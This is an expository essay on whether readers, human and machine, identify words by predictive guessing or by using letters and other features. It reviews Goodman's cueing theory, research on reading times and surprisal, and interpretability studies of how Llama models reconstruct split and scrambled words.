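# Whether language models process text by predictive guessing or by feature use

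## What would it mean for a language model to read by guessing?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which developers first train to predict the next piece of text in enormous collections of writing. In 1967 the American education researcher Kenneth Goodman proposed that people read by predicting words and taking in just enough print to check the prediction. His opponents held that readers identify each word from its letters. Since language models learn by predicting, one can also ask whether they take in what the text in front of them contains or supply what such texts usually contain.

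A language model reads by guessing if it picks a word or answer because it is likely, in general or in context, and relies little on the evidence that identifies it. The alternative is feature use. A feature is a property of the text, such as a letter, a part of speech or a fact. A model uses a feature if changing the model's representation of it changes the output in the way expected for that feature.

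### Goodman's guessing game

Goodman came to his theory by listening to people read aloud. He began in 1962 at Wayne State University in Detroit, where he gave readers texts they had not seen before and noted where the spoken words differed from the printed ones. He called these differences "miscues" rather than "errors" because he did not regard them as faults. In *Reading Miscues*, Goodman (1988) recalled that he published the concept in 1965, his model of reading in 1967 and a full classification of miscues in 1969. He also recalled that he wrote the model and the classification at about the same time, and that each supported the other.

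*At a Loss for Words*, the journalist Hanford's 2019 investigation of American reading lessons, describes the model's three kinds of cue. Suppose a reader has yet to identify the word after "The girl saddled her". Graphic cues are the letters, which might show that the word is short and starts with a p. Syntactic cues come from the grammar, which calls for a noun or an adjective before a noun. Semantic cues come from the meaning, since a girl might saddle a horse or a pony. On Goodman's account, the reader samples from these cues, predicts a word, checks that it looks right and makes sense, and moves on. "Skill in reading involves not greater precision, but more accurate first guesses," he wrote, and he expected children to use fewer graphic cues as they got better. Marie Clay, a New Zealand psychologist who developed similar ideas independently, also believed that letters were the least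 reliable of the three cues.

Bever, in *All Language Understanding is a Psycholinguistic Guessing Game*, gives a sympathetic restatement of the guessing theory. Suppose a fast reader picks up only some of the letters of "the dog barked loudly", something like "txe dxg xarked loxxly", where each x marks a letter the eye missed. Those fragments fit both the right sentence and "toe dig marked lovely", which makes no sense. Bever argues that meaning helps the reader reject the nonsensical candidate and also influences which letters the reader takes to be there. The reader uses some of the print to guess the sentence, works out what wording that guess would produce, and matches the wording against the print. Bever adds that the reader does not hallucinate the entire input, because the guess has to account for enough of the letters. Even this sympathetic account therefore relies partly on the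 print, which raises the question of how much.

Miscues were Goodman's main evidence. A young reader of Bever's sentence might say "the dog was barking loudly" or "the dog barked a lot", which keeps the meaning and many of the letters. In an interview with Hanford at age 91, Goodman gave the example of a child who reads the printed word "horse" as "pony". The two words share only an "o", so the child is very unlikely to have got "pony" from the letters. Goodman thought the child would still follow the story, and that the purpose of reading is to make sense of the text. By contrast, a child who reads "house" as "horse" keeps nearly all the letters but loses the meaning.

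Each miscue gives some indication of which cue the reader followed. Miscues are less helpful as a sample of reading in general, because they are by definition the places where the reader did not say the printed word. Everywhere else, what the reader said fits either theory, because a correct guess and an exact reading sound the same.

### The letters-first view

The best-known rival to Goodman's account appeared five years later. In *One Second of Reading*, Gough (1972) described reading as a rapid series of steps: the reader forms a brief visual image of the print, identifies the letters one by one, converts them into an abstract representation of the word's sounds, and uses that to reach the meaning. Nicholson, in *Good Readers Don't Guess*, presented the dispute as one between these two papers, with Goodman describing a "top down" process and Gough a "bottom up", serial one. Nearly two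 decades after proposing the model, Gough wrote that it had been precise enough to falsify and had turned out to be false.

Researchers kept the central claim after they gave up the model. In *Context-dependent similarity effects in letter recognition*, Kinoshita, Robidoux and colleagues (2015) start from the premise that readers must identify a word's letters to read it. They report a general consensus that readers do this through abstract letter identities, which are the same for "g" and "G" and across typefaces. According to the research Hanford summarises, skilled readers very quickly recognise a word as a sequence of letters, which is how they tell "house" from "horse" at once.

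Part of the disagreement comes from a misunderstanding, which Hanford traces to a meeting in Sacramento in the early 1990s. Teachers there drew the three-cue diagram for the psychologist Marilyn Adams, who thought it made perfect sense as a picture of how readers understand a text. She realized only later that the teachers also took it as a picture of how readers identify the words. Both sides agree that context helps people understand what they read, but they disagree about whether readers also rely on it to identify the words.

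There are positions in between. Wong, Reichle and Veldre (2024), in *Prediction in reading*, distinguish theories by when context takes effect. In classic modular theories, context affects only how easily a word fits into the sentence once the reader has recognised it. In others, the sensory input first activates a set of candidate words, and context then helps to choose among them. In interactive theories, context is available before the reader has processed the word at all. Wong and colleagues also record an old objection to prediction as a strategy: most natural sentences allow many continuations, so a reader who predicts one particular word will usually be wrong. The standard reply is that a reader can expect a verb, or a certain kind of thing, without expecting a particular word.

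### How a language model takes in text

Before a text reaches a language model, a separate program splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The model uses this number to look up the token's embedding, a vector (a long list of numbers) stored in a table. A given token always starts with the same embedding, whatever text surrounds it.

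The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an operation called attention updates the vector at each position with information from earlier positions, using weights that the model computes afresh for each text. The vector for "bank" can therefore depend on whether it follows a passage about rivers or one about loans. A small network then transforms each vector separately. Both operations add their results to the incoming vector, so information from the original embedding can persist through many layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation. The model uses the last token's activation in the final layer to compute a score for every entry in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. To generate text, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

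*On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics* (2024) gives the formal definition: a language model is a probability distribution over strings. The prefix probability of a string is the probability that a text drawn from that distribution begins with it. The probability of the next token is then a ratio:

P(next token | text so far) = prefix probability of (text so far + token) ÷ prefix probability of (text so far)

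Psychologists mostly work with surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability. In base 2, a token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 0.001 has a surprisal of about 10 bits.

In work on language models, "feature" can mean either a property of the text or whatever represents that property in the activations, usually a direction. An activation of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a mixture of those numbers. If the activations of plural nouns lie further along some direction than those of singular nouns, that direction is a candidate for the model's plural feature. That features correspond to directions is a working assumption, and it may not hold for every property. Finding a direction also doesn't show that the model uses it, since it may not affect the later layers. To show that, researchers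 have to intervene, for instance by removing the direction and seeing what happens to the output.

### Three things called prediction

People often say that language models "just predict the next word". That phrase can refer to how developers train the model, what the model produces, or how it recognises its input, and people debating whether models guess often switch between these meanings.

As a training objective, prediction is a method of scoring. The training software compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average surprisal. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) defines a large language model as a neural network "typically trained to predict the next word". This objective determines what counts as success but leaves open how the model achieves it. Often the best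 way to predict the next word is to register the earlier text exactly. In "The vet examined the pony, gave it an injection and sent the bill to the owner of the", the next word is probably "pony", but the model has to have kept track of which animal it was to predict that. A model that had registered a horse instead would score worse. Developers also train chat models further by rewarding good answers, so likely text is no longer the only thing these models have learned to produce.

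Prediction, as an output, is a list of probabilities for the next token. Comparable probabilities can be obtained from people with a cloze task, in which participants complete a sentence with the first word that comes to mind. A word's cloze probability is the share of responses that use it. After "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly a", for example, people readily come up with "kite". Neither kind of probability reveals the process that produced it. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) makes this point about both models and people, and calls for a formal account of how each generates predictions before researchers replace the cloze task with model estimates.

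When prediction is a means of recognition, it helps identify a word that is already on the page. This is the sense Goodman meant. It does not follow from the other two senses, because a system could learn by predicting and produce excellent predictions on request without ever using a prediction to identify its input.

### What remains for a model to guess

A language model does not need to recognise the tokens in typed text, because it looks up each token's embedding in a table by the token's number. Suppose it has given "horse" a probability of 0.9 and the next token is "pony". It still retrieves the embedding for "pony", and would do so even if it had given "pony" one chance in a million. The lookup has no equivalent of poor light, small type or hurried reading, so the model cannot misread "pony" as "horse" at the point of input, as a child might.

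The model can still make a mistake after it receives the token for "pony". At that position, attention can draw on earlier activations that carry the expectation of a horse, and the model may later answer a question about the animal as if it were a horse. More generally, the model can guess wherever it has to infer something that the token numbers don't specify.

Spelling is one such place. The number for "pony" contains no letters, so a model that can spell the word must have learned the spelling in training. A typing error such as "pnoy" may arrive as a different set of tokens, from which the model has to work out the intended word. Meaning is another, as with "bank". Sentence structure can also be open. Bever's example "The lobsters were ready to eat" can mean that the lobsters were about to eat or that they were ready to be eaten. The answer to a factual question is usually not in the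 text, and the model may retrieve a stored fact or produce whichever name most often appears near such questions.

A model is closest to the situation of a human reader when it processes images of text. A vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text, receives a photographed page as vectors computed from patches of the picture. The printed words come without token numbers, so the model has to identify them from their appearance, and it can misread them much as a person can.

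### Weighing letters against context

One formula covers both theories of reading. It comes from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for combining new evidence with prior knowledge:

P(word | letters, context) ∝ P(letters | word) × P(word | context)

The last term, the prior, is the probability of the word before the reader looks at it. The term before it, the likelihood, is the probability of this visual impression if that word is the one on the page. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each candidate word's product by the sum of the products for all candidates gives probabilities that add up to 1. The formula assumes that context has no effect on how a given word looks on the page.

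Researchers already use this scheme to model human readers. *Lexical Processing Strongly Affects Reading Times But Not Skipping During Natural Reading* calculates how well a reader could identify the next word from a noisy glimpse of it. In one version, the prior expectation comes from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the evidence comes from a separate model of vision.

In a reversed version of Goodman's example, the printed word is "pony" and the context favours "horse". Using invented numbers, context alone gives "horse" a probability of 0.9 and "pony" 0.1.

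| Print | "pony": likelihood × prior | "horse": likelihood × prior | Resulting probability of "pony" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 | 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 | 0.99 |
| Blurred | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.16 |

Context favours "horse" by nine to one, so the reader will conclude "pony" only if the letters favour it by more than nine to one. Clear print favours "pony" by 990 to one, so the context hardly matters, but blurred print favours it by less than two to one, and the reader wrongly concludes "horse".

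The reader in both rows follows the same rule and gives the letters full weight. Saying "horse" in the second row is a reasonable mistake and does not show that the reader neglects the print. One way to represent neglect is to raise the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1 before multiplying. A power of 1 leaves the formula unchanged, and a power of 0 gives a reader who ignores the letters and reports whatever the context suggests. At a power of one quarter, the clear print in the example yields "pony" with a probability of only 0.38, so this reader says "horse" even though "pony" is perfectly legible on the page. In this picture, guessing and reading are opposite ends of a scale, and the weight on each source varies along it.

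The formula also explains why a reader who uses the letters fully can look like a guesser. *A backwards glance at words* describes the Bayesian Reader, a model of word recognition in which information about the letters becomes clearer over time. The reader responds once the probability of a word passes a threshold, such as 0.95. With the priors above, "horse" reaches 0.95 when the letters favour it by just over two to one, while "pony" needs 171 to one. The reader therefore needs less time to recognise the expected word, even though the threshold is the same for both.

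*Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour* goes further with a simulated reader that chooses where to look next and when to stop, balancing accuracy against time and effort. Like Goodman's reader, it samples the print and can stop early when the context is strong. So Goodman's theory differs from this one mainly in how little print he thought a reader needed.

*Interaction in Spoken Word Recognition Models* notes that the brain probably approximates Bayes' theorem in such cases without literally calculating it, and we should not assume that language models calculate it either. The theorem is still useful because it gives the answer that a reader with no bias towards either source would reach, and we can compare real readers and models with that answer.

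### Cue conflict tests

When letters and context agree, how much weight a reader gives to each makes no difference to the answer. If the printed word is "horse" and the context favours "horse", a reader who uses every letter and a reader who uses none will both say "horse". Ordinary text is mostly what a reader would expect, so high accuracy on it is poor evidence about whether a child or a model is guessing.

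In a cue conflict test, the evidence points to one answer and the likely continuation points to another. The more familiar method is to remove a cue. For example, Scientific American's *To Read with Speed, Get Hooked on Phonics, and…* reports an experiment in which researchers shuffled the words to remove context, mixed in capitals to spoil the shapes of words, and substituted similar-looking letters to block letter-by-letter decoding. Removing a cue shows how much a reader gains from it, but only a cue conflict test shows which cue prevails when two disagree.

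A fair test needs a surprising word and evidence for it strong enough that an unbiased reader would follow it. Otherwise, an answer that fits the context proves nothing, as in the blurred row of the table. The experimenter should also test the context and the word separately, by asking the model to fill in the missing word from context alone and to identify the word without context. These two results stand in for the prior and the likelihood. Varying the strength of either one then shows where the answer flips, which is more informative than a single right or wrong answer.

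Even a well-made test of this sort measures only the model's answer. A model that reports "horse" where the text has "pony" may have lost the information about "pony" before its later layers, or it may have represented "pony" correctly throughout those layers but still produced the word it expected. Both failures give the same answer, so telling them apart requires experiments on the model's activations.

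## Do people read by guessing?

Goodman held that context helps readers identify words, and that readers need fewer of the letters as they improve. Researchers have tested both claims and found that context helps, especially children who are still learning. But poor readers rely on it more than skilled readers do, which is the opposite of what Goodman expected. Context still affects how long skilled readers look at a word, and much of the recent research is about what form that effect takes.

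### Words in lists and in stories

For his 1965 study, Goodman had 100 first, second and third graders in Michigan read aloud a list of words from a story and then the story itself. He counted how many of the words each child missed on the list they then read correctly in the story. In the Reading Hall of Fame's *Biography from the History of Reading Sig group*, he recalled that first graders got two-thirds of them right and third graders four-fifths. He used the lists mainly to choose a story that each child would find somewhat hard, but he also wanted to check the common belief among teachers that children can read words in a story that they can't read in a list. Goodman later called this "a modest, unfunded study", but it became famous. In *Context Cues in Reading*, Nicholson, Bailey and McArthur (1991) call it a classic that supports the teachers' belief, and put the gain in accuracy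 at 60% to 80%.

The design probably exaggerates that gain. The children always read the list first, so they had practised the words before they read the story. The scoring is a bigger problem, because it counts only the words a child missed on the list. Suppose a child reads each of 100 hard words correctly half the time, with or without a story. She misses about 50 on the list, then reads about 25 of those correctly in the story, which counts as a 50% gain. She also misses about 25 words in the story that she had read correctly on the list, but these aren't counted. A fairer comparison would have half the children start with the story, and would subtract the words lost from the words gained.

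Children do seem to read more words correctly in context, though, even in studies with a different design. Landi et al. gave children aged five to eight some words that they could not yet read, either in context or alone, and later tested what they had learned. The children read more words correctly in context, but they remembered words better if they had met them alone, and this benefit was larger for the less skilled readers. The researchers had expected the result because they thought a child who has context pays less attention to the word's written form.

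Some children do guess the way Goodman's critics feared. Hanford describes a first grader in Oakland, California, who came to a page with a picture of a dog licking a bone. The text was "My little dog likes to eat with me," but the boy read out "My dog likes to lick his bone" and carried on, unaware of the difference. This was an accidental cue conflict test, and the boy followed the picture instead of the text.

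### Which readers lean on context

In 1975 Keith Stanovich, then a doctoral student in psychology at the University of Michigan, and a fellow student began testing Goodman's claim about skill. They gave word-reading tasks to readers of various ages and abilities, expecting skilled readers to use context more. According to Hanford, all their results showed the opposite. Poorer readers relied more on context to recognise words, while skilled readers recognised them immediately without it. Other researchers have since found the same in similar experiments.

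Bayes' theorem suggests that context should influence readers more when the print gives them weaker evidence. A child who knows few spellings gets weak evidence even from clear print, much as a good reader does from blurred print, so the child relies more on context. The child may still be following the same rule as the adult. David Kilpatrick, a psychologist who studies reading difficulties, told Hanford, "They sample from the letters because they're not good at sounding them out."

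On this view, readers improve because they get better at using the letters. A child who already knows the spoken word "pony" links each of its sounds to the letters on the page, and after doing this a few times recognises the written word on sight. Guessing would also be a poor basis for fluent reading. In experiments Hanford reports, even skilled readers correctly predicted only a fraction of words from context.

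Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, analyse two collections of eye-movement records, one from 470 people reading short passages and the other from 14 people reading a novel. Excluding skipped words, readers' eyes stopped only once on 82.5% of words in the passages and 88.7% in the novel before moving on. Readers generally spend less than a quarter of a second on a word at first pass. Times this short are compatible with both rapid recognition of the letters and guessing. To tell the two apart, we need to know how the time changes when a word is unexpected.

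### The defenders' reply

Cueing still has defenders among reading researchers. Tierney and Pearson (2024), in *Fact-checking the Science of Reading*, argue that its critics have misread both the theory and the evidence. They point out that prominent models of skilled reading combine the same three kinds of information as Goodman's. In David Rumelhart's 1977 model, separate stores of knowledge about spelling, grammar and meaning each supply candidates for a word, and a central process selects the best one and revises its choice as more print comes in. Stanovich himself built on that model. Tierney and Pearson think that by "guessing" Goodman meant something closer to "informed hypothesis testing", and they partly wish he had called it that.

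Tierney and Pearson also object to drawing lessons for teaching from comparisons of good and poor readers, because these show how the two groups differ but not what happens to children who learn to use several cues. For that, they turn to the Interactive Strategies Approach, which teaches children phonics thoroughly and also how to check a word against its context. They report that it produced better results than phonics alone for a range of readers, including children who had difficulty with decoding.

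This is a reasonable defence of a teaching method, but it gives weaker support to Goodman's theory. Gough's successors also accept that context plays some part, so the existence of models with three kinds of information does not show how much weight each kind gets. Tierney and Pearson themselves report that children taught with the Interactive Strategies Approach came to rely more on spelling and less on context as they progressed, which is the reverse of what Goodman had predicted.

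### How expectation affects reading time

The guessing theory is right only that skilled readers have expectations and that these affect how they read. People recognise "bridge" faster in "The boat passed under the bridge" than in "The artist was painting the bridge". Experiments have also found that readers skip predictable words more often, though this effect may be small in natural reading. *Lexical Processing Strongly Affects Reading Times But Not Skipping During Natural Reading* reports that the ease of recognising a word affects how long people look at it but not whether they skip it.

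A slower response to an unexpected word is evidence against pure guessing. If a reader expects "horse" and slows down at "pony", she must have noticed from at least some of the letters that the word was not "horse", because she would not have slowed down if she had ignored them.

Researchers disagree about the shape of the relationship between a word's probability and its reading time, and the disagreement bears on what kind of expectation readers have. One kind of reader might guess a single word at a time, saving a fixed amount of time, say 100 milliseconds, when the guess is right and nothing when it is wrong. If she guesses each word as often as it turns up in that context, she will guess a word with a probability of 20% one time in five and save an average of 20 milliseconds on it. Another kind of reader might prepare for many words at once, each in proportion to its probability, and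 save 20 milliseconds on that word every time. For both readers, the average saving is proportional to the word's probability, so a graph of reading time against probability is a straight line.

Other theories predict that reading time rises with a word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. In surprisal theory, readers constantly revise the probabilities of all possible interpretations of a sentence. The size of the revision a word causes equals the word's surprisal, so reading time should be proportional to surprisal.

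The Bayesian Reader derives nearly the same curve from how readers use the letters. In the earlier example, the context favours "horse" over "pony" by nine to one. If each moment of looking doubles the odds in favour of the right word, the reader needs about one doubling to be sure of "horse" and between seven and eight to be sure of "pony". Time therefore grows with the logarithm of the odds that the letters have to overcome. So we would expect a logarithmic effect from a reader who starts with an expectation and uses the print fully.

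The two kinds of curve differ most for improbable words:

| Fall in a word's probability | Linear effect (share of the largest possible saving) | Logarithmic effect (in tenfold steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 91% to 20% | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 20% to 1% | 0.19 | 1.30 |
| 1% to 0.01% | 0.01 | 2.00 |

The bottom row matters most for the guessing theory. A reader who guesses one word at a time will almost never have guessed a word with a probability of 1% or 0.01%, so she should read both kinds equally slowly. If people take longer over the less likely word, their expectations must distinguish between words they would almost never have guessed.

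### Linear or logarithmic?

Brothers and Kuperberg, in *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*, tested how a word's predictability affects processing time. They used specially written sentences that placed the same word in three contexts, such as "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear glasses", "She looks very different when she has to wear glasses" and "Her mother was adamant that she has to wear glasses". In a separate cloze task, about 90 people completed each sentence, and on average 91%, 20% and 1% of them supplied the critical word in the three contexts, respectively. The researchers then timed 216 people reading the sentences one word at a time and 36 people naming pictures after hearing a context. They also pooled eight earlier eye-tracking studies with 218 participants in all. The effect of predictability was linear in all three datasets.

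Shain, Meister and colleagues, in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, reached the opposite conclusion from ordinary texts. They combined six English datasets, with more than 2.2 million data points in total, and took word probabilities from five language models, ranging from simple counts of word sequences to GPT-3. When they fitted a statistical model flexible enough to produce any of the proposed curves, the result was logarithmic. They also compared fixed shapes on data held back from the fitting, and the logarithmic curve again did better than the linear one. Reading times kept rising as a word's probability fell below about 2%, where a linear effect would have barely changed them.

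Each method is weak where the other is strong. Researchers don't control which words appear in a natural text, and improbable words tend to be rare as well. Brothers and Kuperberg point out that word frequency has a known logarithmic effect of its own, which an analysis of natural text could mistake for an effect of context. They were criticizing an earlier study, and Shain and colleagues did adjust for frequency, but statistical adjustment never separates the two effects as cleanly as an experiment. A cloze task with 90 people, however, can't distinguish a probability of 0.5% from one of 0.005%. Shain and colleagues estimate that it would take millions of responses per sentence to match a language model's precision for very improbable words, where the two theories differ most.

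The two teams may not be measuring the same quantity. *Large-scale cloze evaluation reveals that token prediction tasks are neither lexically nor semantically aligned* (Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang, 2024) compared models' predictions with human completions of 3,085 sentences. Most of the models underestimated the probabilities of people's answers by several orders of magnitude. Pythia-160M, a small model, ranked the most popular human answer first only 28% of the time. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people's most common answer was "hive", while GPT-2 rated "bee" more likely. The models were small by today's standards, with at most 2.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but GPT-2 is one of the models that reading researchers use most. If a word has a cloze probability of 20% and a model gives it 0.2%, the same reading times will form a different curve when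 plotted against each measure.

For improbable words, evidence from natural text is stronger than evidence from cloze tasks, which hardly cover them. The natural-text evidence counts against the view that readers guess one word at a time. Even a linear effect would not show that readers guess this way, since preparing for many words at once would produce it too. Brothers and Kuperberg favour this graded kind of preparation. So neither side's account requires Goodman's view that readers make a guess and sample the print to confirm it.

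### Language models as measuring instruments

Most of this research uses a language model to estimate how predictable each word is. The researcher runs a text through the model and records the surprisal of every word. People read the same text while an eye tracker or a computer times them. The researcher then predicts the reading times from word length and frequency, adds surprisal, and checks how much the predictions improve on data left out of the fitting.

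In *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models for Human Real-Time Comprehension*, Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) tested how well surprisal from more than two dozen models they had trained themselves predicted human reading times. In general, the better a model was at predicting the next word, the more its surprisal helped to predict reading times. For a while, it seemed that better language models would also be better tools for studying human reading.

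That pattern has not held for larger models. Beyond a certain point, models that predict text better give worse estimates of reading time. One reason seems to be that they predict rare words too well, partly because they were trained on far more text than any person reads. They therefore assign low surprisal to words that still slow people down.

Michaelov and Levy offer a simpler account, in which the reading of ordinary text reflects very local statistics. An n-gram model estimates a word's probability by counting short sequences of words. A bigram model uses only the preceding word, a trigram model uses the preceding two, and a unigram model uses only the word's overall frequency. In the data from the short passages, surprisal from unigrams and bigrams correlated most strongly with most measures of reading time, and the correlation weakened as the sequences got longer.

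Michaelov and Levy then followed neural language models through training. These models tend to match word frequencies first, then bigrams, then trigrams, and then subtler patterns. In the Pythia family, the resemblance to bigrams and trigrams peaks after about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens, and the fit to human reading times peaks at around the same point. They repeated the analysis with two other families of models and with the data from the novel. In every case, the more closely a model's surprisal tracked bigram surprisal, the more closely it tracked the time readers spent on a word at first pass. The correlation between these two degrees of fit was always at least 0.96.

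They attribute this to timing, since the eye has to start planning its next movement while the brain is still working out how the previous word fits into the sentence. The expectations that influence that movement must therefore often rest on something cruder than a full understanding of the text, perhaps just the last word or two. They don't claim that all human expectation works this way. Readers also respond to grammatical links over longer distances, and more powerful models are better at predicting some other measures, including brain responses. But on this evidence, the expectations that affect reading time are mostly shallow, whereas Goodman thought readers predicted from the grammar and meaning of the whole sentence.

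Much of what looks like prediction may also be familiarity with common words. In *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics*, Hopton, Re and colleagues (2026) compared frequency with surprisal in context across eleven languages, estimating both from the same language model. Frequency better predicted how long people looked at a word before moving on. In their example, "The soup was seasoned with" is followed by "salt", with a surprisal of about 3, or "coriander", with a surprisal of about 8.6. Without context, a standard frequency list puts the two words about as far apart, at 14.6 and 20.1. The context makes both words more likely by nearly the same factor, and "salt" remains more likely because it is more common. When the researchers estimated frequency from the language model instead, the context helped "coriander" more, so this result depends on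 how frequency is estimated. Context still has its own effect, since Wilcox and colleagues found that surprisal improved their predictions even after they accounted for frequency. But a raw correlation between surprisal and reading time overstates that effect.

### Why a good fit shows nothing about the model

A model whose surprisal matches human reading times doesn't necessarily read as people do. The analysis uses only one number per word, and any system that produced the same numbers would fit equally well. A bigram model is a table of counts with no representation of letters, grammar or meaning, yet it is good at predicting how long people look at words. Wilcox and colleagues also scored their models on 34 tests of grammar. Among models that predicted the next word equally well, those with higher grammar scores did not fit reading times significantly better.

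Another reason is that a model's surprisal at "pony" depends on a probability it computed from the preceding words, before it received the token. A person who slows down at an unexpected "pony" has already begun to take in the print, but we can't tell from a model's high surprisal what it does with the word afterwards.

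## Does a model recognise words by their letters or by their context?

A misspelled word is the closest equivalent of blurred print for a model that receives only typed text. The letters still give some evidence of the intended word, and the context may give more. Researchers can scramble the letters, remove the context or do both, and then test how well the model recovers the word. The results are harder to interpret than those of similar experiments with people, because a language model never receives the letters themselves.

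### How tokens hide spelling

Many models split text into tokens with a method called byte-pair encoding, which keeps common words whole and breaks rarer ones into pieces that often mean nothing by themselves. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which the tokenizer for Meta's Llama 2 splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". It splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four.

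Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, point out that if "person" is a single token, a model receives "peorsn" as an entirely different input. A human reader can see that the two share all six letters, but the model can connect them only through what it learned in training, perhaps from texts with typing errors.

One stray letter can replace a word's token with different ones. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", which is one token, and "youneg", which is split into "you" and "neg". We might therefore expect spelling mistakes to harm models more than they harm people.

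An early paper, *Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023), tested whether several models could restore scrambled sentences from news stories that were probably too recent for the models to have memorised. The hardest version scrambled all the letters of every word, so that "Jon Rahm won the" became "oJn amRh wno het". GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, reduced the edit distance to the original sentence by 95%. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The other models came fairly close to GPT-4 when the first and last letters of each word stayed in place, but fell well behind when those moved too. Because GPT-4 saw whole sentences, its success doesn't show how much it relied on the letters and how much on the context.

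### How a model reassembles words

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split words that Llama 2 normally receives as one token, so that "cats" arrived as "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they compared the activation of the last piece with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. If the closest embedding was the one for "cats", they counted the word as recovered. About halfway through the model's 32 layers, more than 80% of the split words met this test, compared with about 40% of words with a typing error, such as a missing letter or two swapped letters.

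The model had the preceding 100 tokens as context in these tests. When Kaplan and colleagues removed this context, the pattern was similar and the recovery rates were only slightly lower. Llama 2 could therefore identify most of the split words from their pieces alone.

The model combines the pieces of a word in two steps. In the first two or three layers, attention at the last piece draws heavily on the earlier pieces. The small network in each layer then adds a vector to the activation, and in some layers this vector resembles the whole word. When the researchers removed only the additions that carried the word, recovery of the word fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random additions had almost no effect.

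The reassembled word also affects the model's answers. Kaplan and colleagues split the names of countries and asked the model for their capitals, and it answered correctly 88% of the time. Accuracy fell to 74% when they removed random additions and to 41% when they removed the ones that carried the country's name. This is a case of feature use because the later layers depend on the reassembled word.

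A model's activations distinguish real words from nonsense mainly once the word is complete, which suggests that the model does more than recognise pieces that often occur together. Kaplan and colleagues made nonsense words by shuffling the pieces of real ones, and used a probe (a simple classifier that reads a property from activations) to tell the two kinds apart. The probe was right up to 89% of the time at the last piece but only 61% at the piece before. The earlier pieces of a real word also often occur together, so co-occurrence alone doesn't explain the gap. Kaplan and colleagues call the model's store of words an "inner lexicon", though 23% of the words that are always split into several pieces never appeared as whole words in any layer.

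Feucht and colleagues trained probes to identify a token, or one of its neighbours, from an activation. At the last piece of a word, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, even for that piece itself. The same happened at the end of names such as "Star Wars", but not at other tokens. This may be a side effect of reassembly. The representation of the whole word seems to overwrite the record of its parts, at least at that position. The earlier pieces keep their own activations, which later attention can still read. But the effect is only a rough guide to which words a model knows. When Feucht and colleagues used it to extract a vocabulary from Wikipedia text, 45% of the sequences from Llama 2 were words or names, compared with only 5% from Llama 3.

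All this is closer to the letters-first view of reading than to Goodman's, with arbitrary pieces of words in place of letters. But splitting "cats" leaves every letter in order, and the model did much worse with real misspellings, where context would be most useful.

### Scrambling letters and removing context

In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) varied the letters and the context together. They took passages from SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension dataset, and chose target words of at least ten letters that are single tokens when spelled correctly. Of 20,000 samples, 7,556 met their requirements.

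Researchers kept each target word's first and last letters in place and scrambled 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the letters in between. At 50%, "relationship" becomes "relatinioshp". They also kept 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the other words in the text and replaced the rest with underscores. They tested all 25 combinations on three Llama models with 1 billion, 3 billion and 70 billion parameters.

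To measure recovery, they compared two activations at each layer. One, o, belongs to the single token of the correctly spelled word, and the other, s, belongs to the last piece of the scrambled word:

score at a given layer = (o · s) ÷ (‖o‖ × ‖s‖)

The numerator, o · s, multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The denominator divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their directions matter. The result is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

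At the input, the scrambled word's score showed no relation to the original word, even with light scrambling. The score then rose through the layers, and by the final layer it was close to 1 when 25% of the inner letters were scrambled, but only about 0.5 when all of them were.

Context made little difference. The curves for different amounts of context nearly coincided, with a slight drop only when no context was left. They also nearly coincided in the 3-billion-parameter model when all the inner letters were scrambled. By this measure, the Llama models did not make up for weak evidence from the letters by relying more on context, unlike the poorer readers in Stanovich's experiments.

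Wang and colleagues then looked at attention, which each layer performs through several parallel heads, each with its own weights. They added up the attention that the last piece of a word gave to all the pieces of that word. This total rose with scrambling, with or without context, and a few heads accounted for much of it. They conclude that models have heads specialised for the form of words. But a correctly spelled target word has one piece and a scrambled one usually has several, so the total would tend to rise anyway.

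In the largest model, unlike the others, the scores of heavily scrambled words fell again in the later layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model reinterprets these words as unrelated to the originals. But it may instead recognise "relatinioshp" as a misspelling of "relationship" and represent the mistake as well as the word, for example because more mistakes may follow. That would lower the score even if the model had identified the word correctly.

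### Did context have a chance to help?

The target words were unusually easy to identify from their letters. Scrambling keeps every letter, and few English words of ten letters or more have the same letters and the same first and last letter as another word, so a perfect anagram solver would rarely need the rest of the sentence. But the models scored only about 0.5 at full scrambling, so context could have improved their scores a lot, and it hardly did. This is the study's best evidence that the models recognised the words from their form.

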